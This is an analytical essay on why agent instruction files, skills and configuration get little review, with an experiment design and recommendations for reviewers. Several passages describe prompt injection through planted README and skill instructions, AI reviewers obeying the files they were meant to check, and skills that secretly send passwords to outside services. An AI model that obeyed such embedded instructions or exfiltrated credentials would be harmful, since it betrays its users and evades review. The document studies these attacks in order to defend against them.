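AI reviewers usually score higher on code. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) report in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* that four tools resolved between 20.1% and 32.1% of human concerns. However, the researchers kept only 234 of 1,313 comments, removing those they couldn't turn into a working test or that a coding agent couldn't resolve. This filtering removed many of the judgments about need and purpose that make instruction files difficult to review.

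*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) is a fairer comparison because it didn't require a test for each concern. Eight models found 15% to 31% of the problems that people had raised about code. A language model judged the matches without requiring a supporting quotation, so easier marking may explain part of the gap with instruction files.

Codex's low score seems partly due to how few comments it makes, which would limit the concerns it recovers in any kind of file. It wrote fewer than 600 characters in 141 of its 446 reviews of instruction-file changes. It also did badly on code in *OpenCodeReview* (2026), using the same GPT-5.5 model. The published precision (27.82%) and F1 score (8.36%) imply that it found only about 5% of the known problems.

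Newer models are much better at finding definite faults in code. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), GPT-6 Sol found 76.2% of known security flaws and Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol found 55.8%. These models don't seem to have published results on instruction files. They would probably beat 3.9%, but whether a rule is missing or unnecessary often depends on what the maintainers want, so there is often no definite answer as there is for a security flaw.

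Newer models can also rely too heavily on the text they are given. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and other models on code with known bugs. Claude Opus 5 raised a problem in the faulty file 91.9% of the time and diagnosed the bug correctly 75% of the time. But in one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both stated that it worked as intended.

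Instruction files could make this worse, because a coding agent may load the file it is reviewing as instructions. Yang and colleagues report several cases in which a reviewer obeyed the rules it was supposed to check. A newer model that follows instructions more reliably might be even more prone to this, unless the review program keeps the proposed file out of the agent's instructions.

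## Which explanations fit the cases

In all seven cases, people or companies accepted something they had barely checked, or had checked and misjudged. Researchers have offered several explanations besides the look of a document. Comparing the cases helps test them, because an explanation that fits a contract taking 16 minutes to read may not fit a one-line command.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What the reader sees | What acts | Who or what carries it out | Measured scrutiny | Missing comparison |
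|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office macros | A letter or table, with a warning bar | A program inside the file | Processor | 23 of 36 people enabled a macro they didn't need | The same program sent as an obvious program file |
| Spreadsheets | A grid of figures | Formulas | Processor | People found about half the planted errors | The same calculation written as program code |
| Terms of service | Legal prose, often behind a link | Contract clauses | Company staff, sometimes a court | 0.17% of shoppers at checkout opened the license | The same clauses shown as a list of settings |
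| Permission prompts | A short question or command | The approved action | Operating system, browser or agent program | 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command | The same command shown as a step in a written plan |
| Updates released as content | Settings or prompt text | Patterns to match, or instructions | Processor or language model | No count of readers; CrowdStrike sent forms to all customers at once | The same change, equally urgent, labeled as code |
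| Skills and READMEs | A how-to guide | Instructions to an agent | Language model | Nobody identified a planted instruction in 45 reviews | The same harm placed in a script |
| Instruction files in pull requests | Project notes among other changed files | Instructions to an agent | Language model | 27.6% of pull requests had a substantive review | A code file of similar length and position |

The scrutiny figures can't be ranked because one counts people who opened a page, another counts people who refused a command, and a third counts pull requests with a certain kind of comment. Every case also lacks the comparison listed in the last column of its row, so no single case can show that looking like a document lowered the scrutiny a file received.

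Six explanations are worth testing against the table. People may look only briefly because they class the file as a document, because reading it takes too much effort, because repetition has dulled their attention, or because they take being offered a choice as a sign that somebody has approved it. Faults may also survive a careful reading because the active part is out of sight or because the reader has no way to check whether the file is correct.

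### Cost, habituation and implied approval

The effort of reading explains the terms of service case best. Reading every privacy policy would take about six working weeks a year, and Plaut and Bartlett's students understood more and refused more often when they saw a summary. Even a little extra effort can matter. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) randomly varied the cookie banners that people saw as they browsed the web, and found that putting options behind extra clicks strongly influenced what people chose. An earlier draft, *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (2024), ranked the extra click as more effective at steering people than purely visual changes to the banner.

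The effort of checking is a poor explanation when there is little to read. The macro warning took seconds to read, and so did most of the prompts that Claude Code's testers approved. Kao and colleagues' participants had already agreed to spend time on the READMEs, and they still didn't identify the planted instructions. CrowdStrike could have tried its update on a few of its own computers with very little effort.

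Habituation fits prompts much better. Testers refused the dangerous command less often after 50 prompts, and in the brain-scanning studies, attention to repeated warnings fell over a working week. Gutfleisch and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Schechter and colleagues removed the security indicators from a bank's website. Users didn't notice and entered their passwords anyway. They had apparently stopped looking at the indicators when they were there.

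Habituation needs repetition, and instruction files haven't been around for long. Most of the instruction files in the pull requests that Yang and colleagues collected were new to their projects. The students in Washington had not studied skills before, so they can hardly have grown tired of reading SKILL.md. They may have carried over a habit from other files, such as skipping a program's manual, but that is different from losing attention through repeated exposure to skills.

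Implied approval is harder to test, because people rarely mention it. It could explain why the Lotus Notes users in Zurko and colleagues' study were willing to run code that their own settings would have blocked. It also fits the participant in Bochum who assumed that the IT department filtered out anything malicious, and the students who told Wen and colleagues that they would rely on other people's judgment of a skill. After the scanner examined each skill, some of these students used its finding to question their first recommendation, while others only reported it. The second group may have treated the scanner as an authority, although Wen and colleagues designed the exercise to keep it from replacing the students' own decisions.

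Browser warnings count against a strong version of this explanation. Firefox offered a way past its malware warning, yet more than nine in ten people turned back. Offering a choice evidently doesn't reassure people when it appears with a plain warning that the site is dangerous. Claude Code users also send back 39% of the plans it offers them. Implied approval probably matters most when people don't understand the choice and nothing else on the screen helps them judge it.

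### Hidden parts and missing oracles

Macros are the clearest case of a hidden active part. A recipient could read every word of an invoice and learn nothing about the macro inside it. A prompt that shows only `python3 setup.py` likewise leaves out what the script contains, and a spreadsheet normally shows results instead of formulas.

Revealing the active part doesn't always help, though. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), seeing the formulas didn't help business students find more errors. A printed version with each formula under its result did seem to reduce false alarms, so visible formulas may have helped the students recognize correct cells.

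The README experiment is stronger evidence against this explanation, because the planted instructions were in plain text. Most of what reviewers miss in an AGENTS.md file is also in plain text. Hiding the active part of a file sometimes makes scrutiny useless, but it can't explain why people overlook text they can see.

The lack of an outside check, or oracle, can explain some of those misses. Yang and colleagues provide rough evidence by testing which human objections three AI reviewers could recover with access to the whole project. The reviewers recovered between 3.4% and 4.9% of the objections that something in an instruction file was incorrect, such as a broken command or a false statement, but only 0.3% to 2.2% of the objections that the text was pointless, unwarranted, in the wrong place or meant for a different reader. An outside fact can settle many objections of the first kind but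 few of the second. But all of these rates are very low, so the lack of an outside check is at most part of the problem.

The lack of an oracle is also an odd explanation for low scrutiny, because someone who knows that no test will catch a mistake has more reason to read closely. Having an oracle can even make people careless. CrowdStrike's staff trusted a validator that had passed every earlier form, and it passed the faulty one too. The students in Washington had a good way to check the script, and a clean result seems to have reassured them about the instructions as well. People could check a spreadsheet by entering numbers with a known answer, but few do so systematically.

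So a missing oracle explains why faults survive after someone has looked. It says little about why so many people don't look.

### What is left for the document category

Several findings still fit the document category better than its rivals. CrowdStrike released code in stages but not configuration, and its later practice showed that the need for speed didn't require this difference. Two Android users skipped the permissions because they took them for legal terms. The Washington students searched the script and tended to treat the instructions as if they carried no risk themselves. Wen and colleagues say the scripts were deliberately harmless, to force students to read the rest of the skill, and that the students' quick approval was a side effect.

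In the largest experiment on the look of a prompt, reported in *Trained to accept?*, people accepted a dialog more readily the more it resembled a software license. Böhme and Köpsell also recorded how quickly people responded and whether they opened the online help, which gave some evidence of how carefully people decided. But people's familiarity with licenses could still explain the result.

Other findings count against the idea that people trust these files because they see them as documents. Reviewers rarely comment on build specifications, even though these look technical. When test code and the program change together, reviewers comment less on the test code. Users reject plans written in English far more often than commands. People who write spreadsheets and programs make mistakes at roughly similar rates. Under xAI's rules, Grok's prompt already counted as code, but an employee still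 changed it without review.

A narrower version of the claim still fits the cases. People and organizations seem to use a file's category to decide which check it needs, if any. They test code or review it line by line, but they sign contracts and glance at manuals when something goes wrong. A file then escapes scrutiny when its category doesn't match its effect, even if nobody is reassured by how it looks. This would explain the neglect of both SKILL.md and CrowdStrike's forms, which no customer could read. If so, calling the same file "code" should also improve the checks even if its appearance stays the same, as CrowdStrike reported after the outage.

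The broader claim that a document's look itself makes readers less critical needs different evidence. Psychologists have studied a similar claim, using texts and pictures that don't trigger any action.

### Experiments on appearance and belief

In *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), 200 people with postgraduate degrees read two abstracts and rated the quality of the research in each from 0 to 100. For each person, one of the two abstracts had an extra sentence that announced a mathematical model and gave an equation. Eriksson had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and it made no sense in either abstract.

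The abstract with the equation gained an average of 4.7 points.

| Field of the participant's degree | People | Average gain from the nonsense equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |

The results for the first two groups are compatible with no effect. Experience with research papers in general didn't protect people. Those who had read over 100 reports were swayed at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical training couldn't evaluate the equation and were impressed by it, but notes that he didn't test this.

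Technical-looking text raised people's opinion of the research. If the effect carries over to behavior-shaping files, someone who can't program might trust a script more than a page of instructions because the script looks like an expert's work. That would count against the claim about documents. However, the experiment didn't vary appearance alone. Readers also learned from the added sentence that the researchers had developed a model, and could have given credit for that without being swayed by the symbols.

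#### Graphs and brain images

Tal and Wansink reported a much larger effect in 2014. According to Mic's *Want to Change Someone's Mind?*, 67% of participants believed that a new drug worked when they read about it in text alone, and 97% did when the text came with a simple graph of the same claim. Tal and Wansink argued that a claim can persuade people because it looks scientific.

Dragicevic and Jansen then ran four replications on two online platforms. FORRT's replication database entry, *Blinded with science*, records that they failed to reproduce the original finding. Aviz's *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* presents the two researchers' alternative explanation that the chart helped people understand how well the drug worked, which would be a good reason to find a claim more convincing. A change of format can affect both understanding and trust, and an experiment that measures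 only belief can't separate the two.

Brain images have a similar history. McCabe and Castel (2008) gave people fictional news articles about neuroscience with a brain image, a bar graph or no picture, and reported that the brain image made the articles more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on this result and couldn't reproduce it. They then ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, combined their data with the original results, and concluded that a brain image has little or no influence.

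Neuroscience language may persuade readers even when brain images don't. Eriksson describes a study by Weisberg and colleagues in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts but not to experts. BPS Research Digest's *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (2013) suggests that the pictures may have added nothing because the articles already contained persuasive neuroscience language. As with the nonsense equation, the effect depends on the reader's training and comes from added text, so it is weak evidence about the effect of presenting the same text in another format.

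#### Ease of reading

Research on reading ease comes closer to testing the effect of appearance alone. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz reported in 1999 that people judged short factual statements true slightly more often when the color of the type made them easy to read. If ease of reading generally has this effect, an instruction in plain English could seem more correct than the same rule in code, at least to people who find English easier to read.

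The next step would be to show that ease also makes people check less. Alter and colleagues found in 2007 that people solved more trick math problems when the text was hard to read, apparently because the difficulty made them think harder. When other researchers pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, the benefit disappeared. In *Mindless Math*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2019) discuss the related idea that people spend less extra time thinking about an answer when it feels right. Their own results put a limit on how strongly reaching an answer easily produces that feeling.

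#### How far these results carry over

These findings apply only weakly to files that act like code. Most participants judged claims they could not check, and nothing happened if they were wrong. A reviewer of AGENTS.md can look at the project, run a command or ask the author. The reviewer may also be responsible for any damage the file causes, so a slight impression of quality should matter less.

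Two striking effects of appearance shrank or vanished when other researchers tried to repeat them, and Eriksson's average effect was under five points out of 100. So if the format of a behavior-shaping file changes how closely people read it, the effect is probably modest, and a small study would either miss or exaggerate it.

### An experiment that would isolate format

No published study appears to have compared how closely people check the same behavior when it is written as code, as configuration and as prose. In the nearest experiments, Galletta and colleagues compared several presentations of a spreadsheet, all of them tables, and Fregnan and colleagues changed the position of files but not their format. The Fregnan experiment is still a good model for such a study, because participants reviewed a realistic change without knowing about the planted faults.

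For the new experiment, researchers could return to the online shop and its logs. Each participant would get a short list of the shop's requirements, including one to keep logs for 90 days, and then decide whether to approve a file of 20 rules. Nineteen would be correct. The faulty one would appear in one of three forms:

```
Code:           if log.age_days > 30: delete(log)
Configuration:  delete_logs_older_than_days = 30
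Prose:          Delete logs older than 30 days.
```

The same fixed program would run all three files so that they behave identically. The prose file would use only a set of standard sentences, so the program wouldn't need a language model to interpret it. The researchers could confirm that the behavior matches by running the three files on the same logs, and they would tell participants beforehand that the format doesn't affect what the program does. The files would have the same number of rules in the same order, and roughly the same number of words.

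The stated source also has to be the same, because people may assume that a programmer wrote the code and a manager wrote the prose. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four security flaws. After each choice, they told participants that a person had written one fix and an AI model the other, although AI models had written both. Some participants then switched to the fix they believed was human, and some admitted that this was why. Most ignored the information, but even a minority who respond to the source could create a false difference between formats.

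The main measure would be the detection rate, the share of participants who point to the 30-day rule and explain what is wrong with it. Researchers would also record reading time and count objections to the 19 correct rules. Asking people how careful they had been would be a poor substitute. Schaffhauser (2014), in *Research*, describes an experiment at Brigham Young University in which users said they cared about keeping their computers secure, but their behavior suggested otherwise.

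#### Separating attention from difficulty

A fault might be harder to find in prose than in code, even for someone who reads every word. To test this, a second group would review the same three files after being told to look for a mistake. If this group finds the fault equally often in every format, but the ordinary reviewers find it less often in prose, then format lowered scrutiny, as the claim predicts. If both groups miss it more often in prose, the more likely cause is that prose is harder to check. If the ordinary reviewers find it equally often in every format, that would count against the claim, provided the study was large enough to detect a difference.

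Participants should be programmers, because other people would struggle with the code for reasons unrelated to attention. Another group could review the prose under the heading "Program" instead of "Project notes". If the heading alone raised the detection rate, the category people assign to a file would matter independently of how the file looks.

Because the experiment uses standardized sentences, a clean result would show the effect of format but not the effect of the vagueness that makes real instruction files hard to review.

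#### How many people it would need

The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose 15% of reviewers find the fault in prose and 25% find it in code. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance (called the power) of detecting one that does. These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard approximation for the number of people in each group:

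n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.15 and p₂ = 0.25, this becomes

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1875) / 0.01 ≈ 247

Each group needs about 250 people, or about 750 for the three formats. If the researchers compare every pair of formats and tighten the significance threshold to account for the three comparisons, they need about 330 per group. Adding participants who search for a mistake would double the total.

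Smaller effects require much larger samples, because halving the difference between two groups roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Telling a 15% detection rate from a 20% one would take about 900 people per group. Fregnan and colleagues had 106 participants in two groups, which was enough to detect the large effect of position on one of the faults they tested. If the detection rate in prose were 15%, a study of that size would have an 80% chance of confirming a difference only if the rate in code were at least about 38%.

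## When trusting a text without checking it is reasonable

Even if that experiment found that people check prose less closely than code, they might be behaving sensibly, since nobody can check everything they rely on. Philosophers have long argued about when a person may accept something without checking it, but most of their accounts concern beliefs and need some adapting for files that make a machine act.

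### Depending on people who know more

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having examined the evidence. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that such a belief can be rational. A layperson can have good reason to trust that an expert has good reasons for the belief, for instance because the expert has done the research, even if the layperson couldn't follow that research.

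Hardwig also argues that people who tried to judge everything for themselves would end up with worse beliefs. His example is a physics paper with 99 authors. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years analyzing roughly a third of the data, so nobody could live long enough to repeat the work alone. Many of the authors wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number.

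This kind of trust depends on someone at the end of the chain having the evidence. A reviewer might approve a command in AGENTS.md because a good programmer proposed it. The programmer might have copied it from a popular project, whose maintainers had let a language model write it. Everyone had some reason to trust the previous source, but perhaps nobody ever ran the command. Hardwig also accepts that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer or may be lying.

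### Believing what people say

Most people believe a stranger who says she grew up in Spokane, although they know nothing about her honesty. The philosopher Tyler Burge defended this habit in 1993. Under his Acceptance Principle, people may accept what someone presents as true if they understand it, unless they have stronger reasons not to.

*Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) reconstructs Burge's argument that a listener may presume a speaker is sincere unless there is a special reason for suspicion. Burge argues that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and a rational source is a sign of truth. People do lie when it suits them, but he holds that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of personal interest.

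Graham accepts the principle for the sake of argument but doubts that it follows from the nature of reason. Something can have a function and still fail at it most of the time. A rabbit's alarm system exists to detect danger, but most of its alarms may be false. If Graham is right, the case for believing strangers may depend on ordinary facts about a setting, such as how often people there lie. An office and a marketplace where anyone can publish a skill could then deserve different default levels of trust.

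In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people stay slightly alert even while trusting others, rather than trusting by default and becoming critical only when something seems wrong. They reason that someone who wasn't already paying attention could hardly notice that something was wrong. They compare conversation to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but keep a low-level watch and become more alert when someone walks erratically.

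Sperber and colleagues also discuss experiments on whether people believe things automatically. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and then told them whether each was true. When the researchers distracted participants at that moment, they tended to remember false sentences as true. But this effect disappeared in a later experiment with sentences such as "Patrick is a good father", where learning that the sentence is false would tell people something useful. Sperber and colleagues conclude that people save effort on claims that don't matter to them. A reviewer who takes AGENTS.md for somebody else's notes might skim it for the same reason.

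### Trusting objects

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a form of trust that applies to things as well as people: relying on something without asking any longer whether it will work. An experienced climber, for example, doesn't think about the rope. A beginner who knows that modern ropes hardly ever break may still worry, and so relies on the rope without yet trusting it.

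Some philosophers reserve the word "trust" for people and organizations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who holds that we can rely on machinery but trust only agents. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, agrees with Nguyen that we can also trust objects. The word matters little here, because people do stop questioning files.

Nguyen and his spouse keep a shared shopping list in an online document. Whoever is at the store buys everything on it, without wondering who added an item or whether it was a mistake. This saves a lot of thought, but it also gives his spouse, and potentially Google, a direct way to influence what he does. Nguyen argues that the efficiency and the vulnerability are inseparable because both come from removing checks.

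People can check something carefully before they start to trust it unquestioningly. A climber, for example, can inspect a rope, decide that it is sound and then stop thinking about it. Nguyen calls people "technologically gullible" only if they let any new technology into their lives and trust it unquestioningly without first considering the risks.

### An argument against accepting instruction files by default

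These accounts suggest an argument that instruction files need more checking than most texts:

1. People may usually accept a text without checking it, unless they have a reason for doubt.
2. This is tolerable partly because a reader stands between the words and any action, and can stop.
3. An instruction file removes this reader or weakens the reader's role.
4. So the permission to accept a text without checking it doesn't automatically carry over to an instruction file.

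#### Do orders get the same permission as statements?

Burge's principle supports premise 1 only for statements. Graham's list of the kinds of speech it covers includes asserting, reporting and testifying, but not giving orders. The instruction "Delete logs older than 30 days" is neither true nor false, so no one can accept it as true.

Orders also require a different kind of authority than assertions do. According to Sperber and colleagues, a person who asserts something claims to know enough to be believed, while a person who requests something claims enough practical or moral authority for others to comply. The reader of an order therefore has to consider whether the writer is entitled to give it, as well as whether it is a good idea.

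The line between statements and orders isn't sharp. "Run the tests with `make check`" is an order, but it implies that the command exists. Schiller describes a passage in which Bertrand Russell in effect treated even plain statements as directives, because the speaker wants the listener to do something about them. Employees follow most of their managers' instructions without investigating them, which seems reasonable. So Premise 1 is probably true of ordinary orders at work, but the reason is the manager's role and knowledge, which Burge's principle doesn't cover and a stranger who publishes a skill doesn't have.

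#### Does a human reader really stop bad instructions?

An assistant who receives a memo to shred the wrong files may shred them without question. Nguyen treats his phone's calendar alerts as "immediate directives" about where to go. Having a person read an instruction before acting on it therefore does not guarantee that a bad one will be caught.

But premise 2 only requires that readers sometimes stop, and they do. Sperber and colleagues point out that people can understand a message without believing or obeying it. Even the trust Nguyen describes gives way to a strong enough reason. For example, a shopper who never questions the list would probably still hesitate if it listed forty cartons of milk.

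Readers who might object can also improve what people write. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) argues that speakers are honest largely because their listeners are vigilant. If that also holds for written instructions, people may write less carefully, or less honestly, for a reader that rarely objects.

Hardwig's point about laypeople is a better objection to premise 2. A patient often can't recognize bad medical advice and so can't stop it, but may still be right to trust the doctor. The doctor's expertise justifies the trust, and the patient's ability to object adds little justification. This is why premise 2 includes the word "partly". The objection also limits the conclusion, because a file from someone who has tested it carefully may deserve acceptance whether or not anyone reads it before an agent acts.

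#### Does an agent remove the reader?

Nguyen borrows a distinction from Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex systems. In a loosely linked system, people interpret what they receive before passing it on, while in a tightly linked one, a computer puts a number from another computer straight into a calculation. Tight links are efficient, but errors pass through them unchecked.

A coding agent is somewhere in between, because the model interprets the text and sometimes declines a bad instruction. Even the older agent that Kao and colleagues tested with planted READMEs didn't follow all of them. A good model may read more carefully than a tired assistant and notice, for example, that a rule contradicts another file in the project. So "removes" is usually too strong in premise 3, and "weakens" is more accurate, particularly when the reason to stop isn't written anywhere the agent can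 see.

### The same sentence in a note and in a file

Suppose the online shop's administrator leaves a colleague, Dana, a note that reads "Delete logs older than 30 days". Dana was in a meeting last week where the company's lawyer asked everyone to keep the spring logs for a court case. She calls the administrator, who had forgotten the request, and nobody deletes anything.

Suppose the administrator puts the same sentence in AGENTS.md, and a programmer who wasn't at the meeting asks an agent to free some disk space. The agent finds the rule, deletes the spring logs and reports that the disk has plenty of room. Nothing in the project mentioned the court case, so even a careful model would have had no reason to stop.

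Whether a person or a machine is the safer reader depends on how much each knows and whether each is free to stop. If Dana is away and a temporary worker who started this morning finds the note, the logs are gone. If the lawyer's request is in the project and the agent has permission to ask questions, the agent may well catch the conflict.

Another difference appears when the instruction is permanent. Suppose the administrator tapes the note to the wall as a standing rule. Once Dana realizes it is wrong, she can take it down, and it will do no more harm. But if an agent declines to follow the sentence in AGENTS.md, the sentence usually stays in the file. The next session loads it again, perhaps for another programmer, and this time the agent may follow it.

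### When a check is worth its cost

People can reasonably leave some texts unchecked, since reading privacy policies alone would take weeks each year. Hardwig observes that even scientists repeat one another's experiments only if the experiment is important and something about it seems "fishy". In other words, they check when a mistake would have serious consequences and seems reasonably likely.

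The same idea gives a simple rule, which is to check a text when the loss you can expect to avoid is greater than the cost of checking:

p × d × h × L > C

Here *p* is the probability that the text contains a serious fault, and *d* is the probability that a check would find it. *h* is the average number of times a fault would do harm if nobody checked, and *L* is the loss each time. *C* is the cost of the check.

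The numbers in this example are invented. The rule about logs has a 2% chance of being seriously wrong, a check would find the fault half the time, and each harmful deletion costs $100. A check therefore saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $100 = $1 for every harmful deletion that a faulty rule would cause. The check takes 20 minutes of a programmer's time, which costs $20. Dana stops a faulty instruction 80% of the time, and an agent stops it 20%.

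| How people use the sentence | Harmful uses if it is wrong | Average saving from a check | Worth $20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana follows a note once | 0.2 | $0.20 | No |
| Dana follows a standing note until she spots the fault and removes it | 0.25 | $0.25 | No |
| An agent loads the file for one task | 0.8 | $0.80 | No |
| An agent acts on the file 200 times, and nobody fixes it | 160 | $160 | Yes |
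| An agent acts on the file repeatedly, but someone fixes it after the first refusal | 4 | $4 | No |

(When someone removes the rule at the first refusal, the harmful uses add up to q + q² + q³ + … = q/(1 − q), where *q* is the chance that the reader follows a faulty instruction. That gives 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for Dana and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the agent.)

Replacing Dana with a less reliable reader makes a single use of the rule four times as harmful, but a check still isn't worth $20. With these numbers, the check is worth its cost once an agent will automatically act on the rule more than 25 times without anyone fixing it.

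The last row is less reassuring than it looks because it assumes the agent has an independent 20% chance of noticing the fault on each run. A model that misses a fault once may miss it every time, so there may never be a refusal to report. People may also notice the missing logs and fix the rule long before the 200th use, which would make an early check less valuable.

The formula also shows when relying on a reputable source makes sense. If a team with a good record wrote the file and the chance of a serious fault is only 0.1%, the check saves $8 even over 200 uses, so skipping it is reasonable. Checking also isn't worth it for a reader who knows too little to judge the file. If that reader would find a fault only 5% of the time, the check saves $16. They would do better to ask someone who understands the file, as Hardwig would advise. But a good reputation doesn't guarantee that a file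 suits a particular project. For example, the shop might break the law by copying a 30-day rule that a respected company correctly uses for its own logs.

A severe enough loss can justify checking even a single note. If the wrong deletion would cost $100,000, checking Dana's note saves $200 on average, even though she would probably catch the mistake herself.

It is also reasonable to check a file once and then stop thinking about it, as the climber does with a rope. But Nguyen points out that climbers have to judge an old rope by its history of use, however good its manufacturer. A rule about logs may likewise need another check when the law changes or an agent gains access to a new set of files, even if nobody has edited it.

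## How to present agent instructions to reviewers

Reviewing an agent's instructions is worthwhile only if the reviewer would probably find a serious fault. The reviewer needs to know what the file can do, see all of it and be able to stop it. Seven changes to the review process could help. No published study appears to have measured whether any of them helps people find more faults in agent instructions, so most of the evidence for them comes from other kinds of files or from automated tests.

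| Recommendation | Tested on agent instructions? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Classify files by effect and name an approver | No, inferred | Failures at CrowdStrike and xAI |
| Review instruction changes apart from code | No, inferred | Where comments fall in pull requests |
| Show the exact text and every linked file, and fix the version | No, inferred | Skills whose outside parts can change |
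| Summarize the authority a file grants | Partly: the accuracy of such checks, not their effect on reviewers | Studies of skills and privacy labels |
| Run fixed tasks with and without the file | Yes, but not as an aid to human reviewers | Trial runs of skills and instruction files |
| Release in stages | No, inferred | CrowdStrike and Cloudflare |
| Refuse unknown sources by default | No, inferred | Office macros |

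### Who has to approve a change

A team can start by listing every file that changes what its agents do, whatever the file looks like. The list would include AGENTS.md, skills, agent settings and any program that adds text to a prompt. The team then names a person who must approve changes to each file, and GitHub can block a merge until that person approves. xAI had a rule that changes to Grok's prompt be reviewed, but apparently nothing blocked unreviewed changes. CrowdStrike checked its updates better once it treated them as code.

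Requiring approval takes the approver's time and causes delays when that person is away. AI reviewers can't fill the role yet, since those that Yang and colleagues tested found few of the concerns people raised.

The main weakness is that any classification will have gaps, as the July 2025 change to Grok's prompt showed. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a skill with permission to write files can alter AGENTS.md and so affect sessions that don't use the skill. Automatic sorting also makes mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort 120 agent tools by effect, such as deleting or spending, using their names, descriptions and expected inputs. In a simulation, rules meant to block one kind of action missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

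An approver can also reduce the work by asking whether a rule belongs in an instruction file. Some reviewers in Yang and colleagues' study objected to rules that an existing program already enforced. Destefanis recommends a hook for any step that must happen every time.

Most changes to agent instructions arrive in pull requests that also change other files, and reviewers often comment only on the other files. Putting instruction changes in a separate pull request would remove that distraction, though how much this would help is unknown.

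Reviewing instruction changes in a separate queue can leave agents with outdated instructions. According to *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026), 65.2% of changes to CLAUDE.md files accompany other changes to the project. If a programmer renames the test command while the matching instruction is still waiting for review, agents will run a command that no longer exists. It would probably be better to keep both changes in one pull request but require a separate approval for the instructions. Changes that respond to a problem, such as an agent's mistake, are easier to separate and could often go through on their own. They made up 48.2% of changes to Copilot's instruction files.

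### What the reviewer has to see

Reviewers should see the exact source text, because a formatted page can hide comments and invisible characters that the model still receives. Destefanis advises reading a skill's instructions, scripts, reference files and any web pages it uses, and comparing each with the skill's stated purpose. Web pages need particular care because their owners can change them after a reviewer approves the skill.

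For the same reason, an approval should apply only to the version the person read. The review system can store a fingerprint of all the files and block the skill if any file changes. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes a "consent gap" between what users approve at installation and what the skill can do later. Outside software widens this gap. Pandey and colleagues found 75 skills that relied on software from an address that a stranger could take over.

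Fixing the version means someone has to approve every update, including urgent security patches. Displaying the full text doesn't ensure that anyone reads it or notices a danger, as the studies of contracts and READMEs showed. So approvers also need help finding the parts that matter.

#### What skill descriptions leave out

Authors could provide some of that help, but few do it thoroughly. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (Wen, May 2026) surveyed 878 SKILL.md files for cybersecurity tasks. A program searched each file for headings and phrases that could help a reader know what to expect.

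| Support for the reader | Share of files |
|---|---|
| What the skill needs or relies on | 92.1% |
| What result it produces | 63.0% |
| Where it doesn't apply | 51.4% |
| An example, sample or test case | 19.0% |
| All four | 2.3% |

If the four supports occurred independently, about 5.7% of the files would have all four. The actual share is less than half that, so authors who include one support don't seem to be following a checklist that covers the rest.

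Wen also examined six skills that analyze network records. Only one included a sample of its output. With the other five, a reader had to read the program code to work out details such as what the output would contain or what format the input needed. An example would thus let more people try a skill on something harmless before relying on it.

The survey measured phrases and did not test understanding. Nobody checked the program's results by hand, and cybersecurity skills may differ from other skills. Wen notes that an example can also mislead, because an author may choose a case that works and omit the ones that don't.

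### Summarizing the authority a file grants

A short summary could direct reviewers' attention better than a description. It would state which files the agent can read, change or delete, whether it can send data over the network, which effects last beyond the session, and what it can do without asking.

Skill authors' own declarations are a poor basis for this summary. The skill format has an optional field, `allowed-tools`, that lists tools the agent may use without a confirmation prompt. Despite its name, the field doesn't stop the agent from using other tools. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of 6,061 skills had the field filled in. It listed less than the skill could do in 457 of those (59%) and matched the skill's abilities in only 166. The field also cannot express access to passwords.

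The summary should therefore come from the files themselves. In *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the code in 4,556 skills with the text of each skill's SKILL.md. Their tool finds sensitive operations in the code, traces how data moves between them and asks a language model whether the text covers them. Two researchers also read every skill and confirmed that 9.4% did something sensitive that the text didn't cover, most often reading a password or access key and sending it to an outside service. The tool found 96.5% of these cases, and 84.8% of its warnings were correct.

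In another 24.3% of skills, the code was merely more specific than the text, for instance by saving a report in a particular folder. A summary that listed all such details would make the important ones hard to notice.

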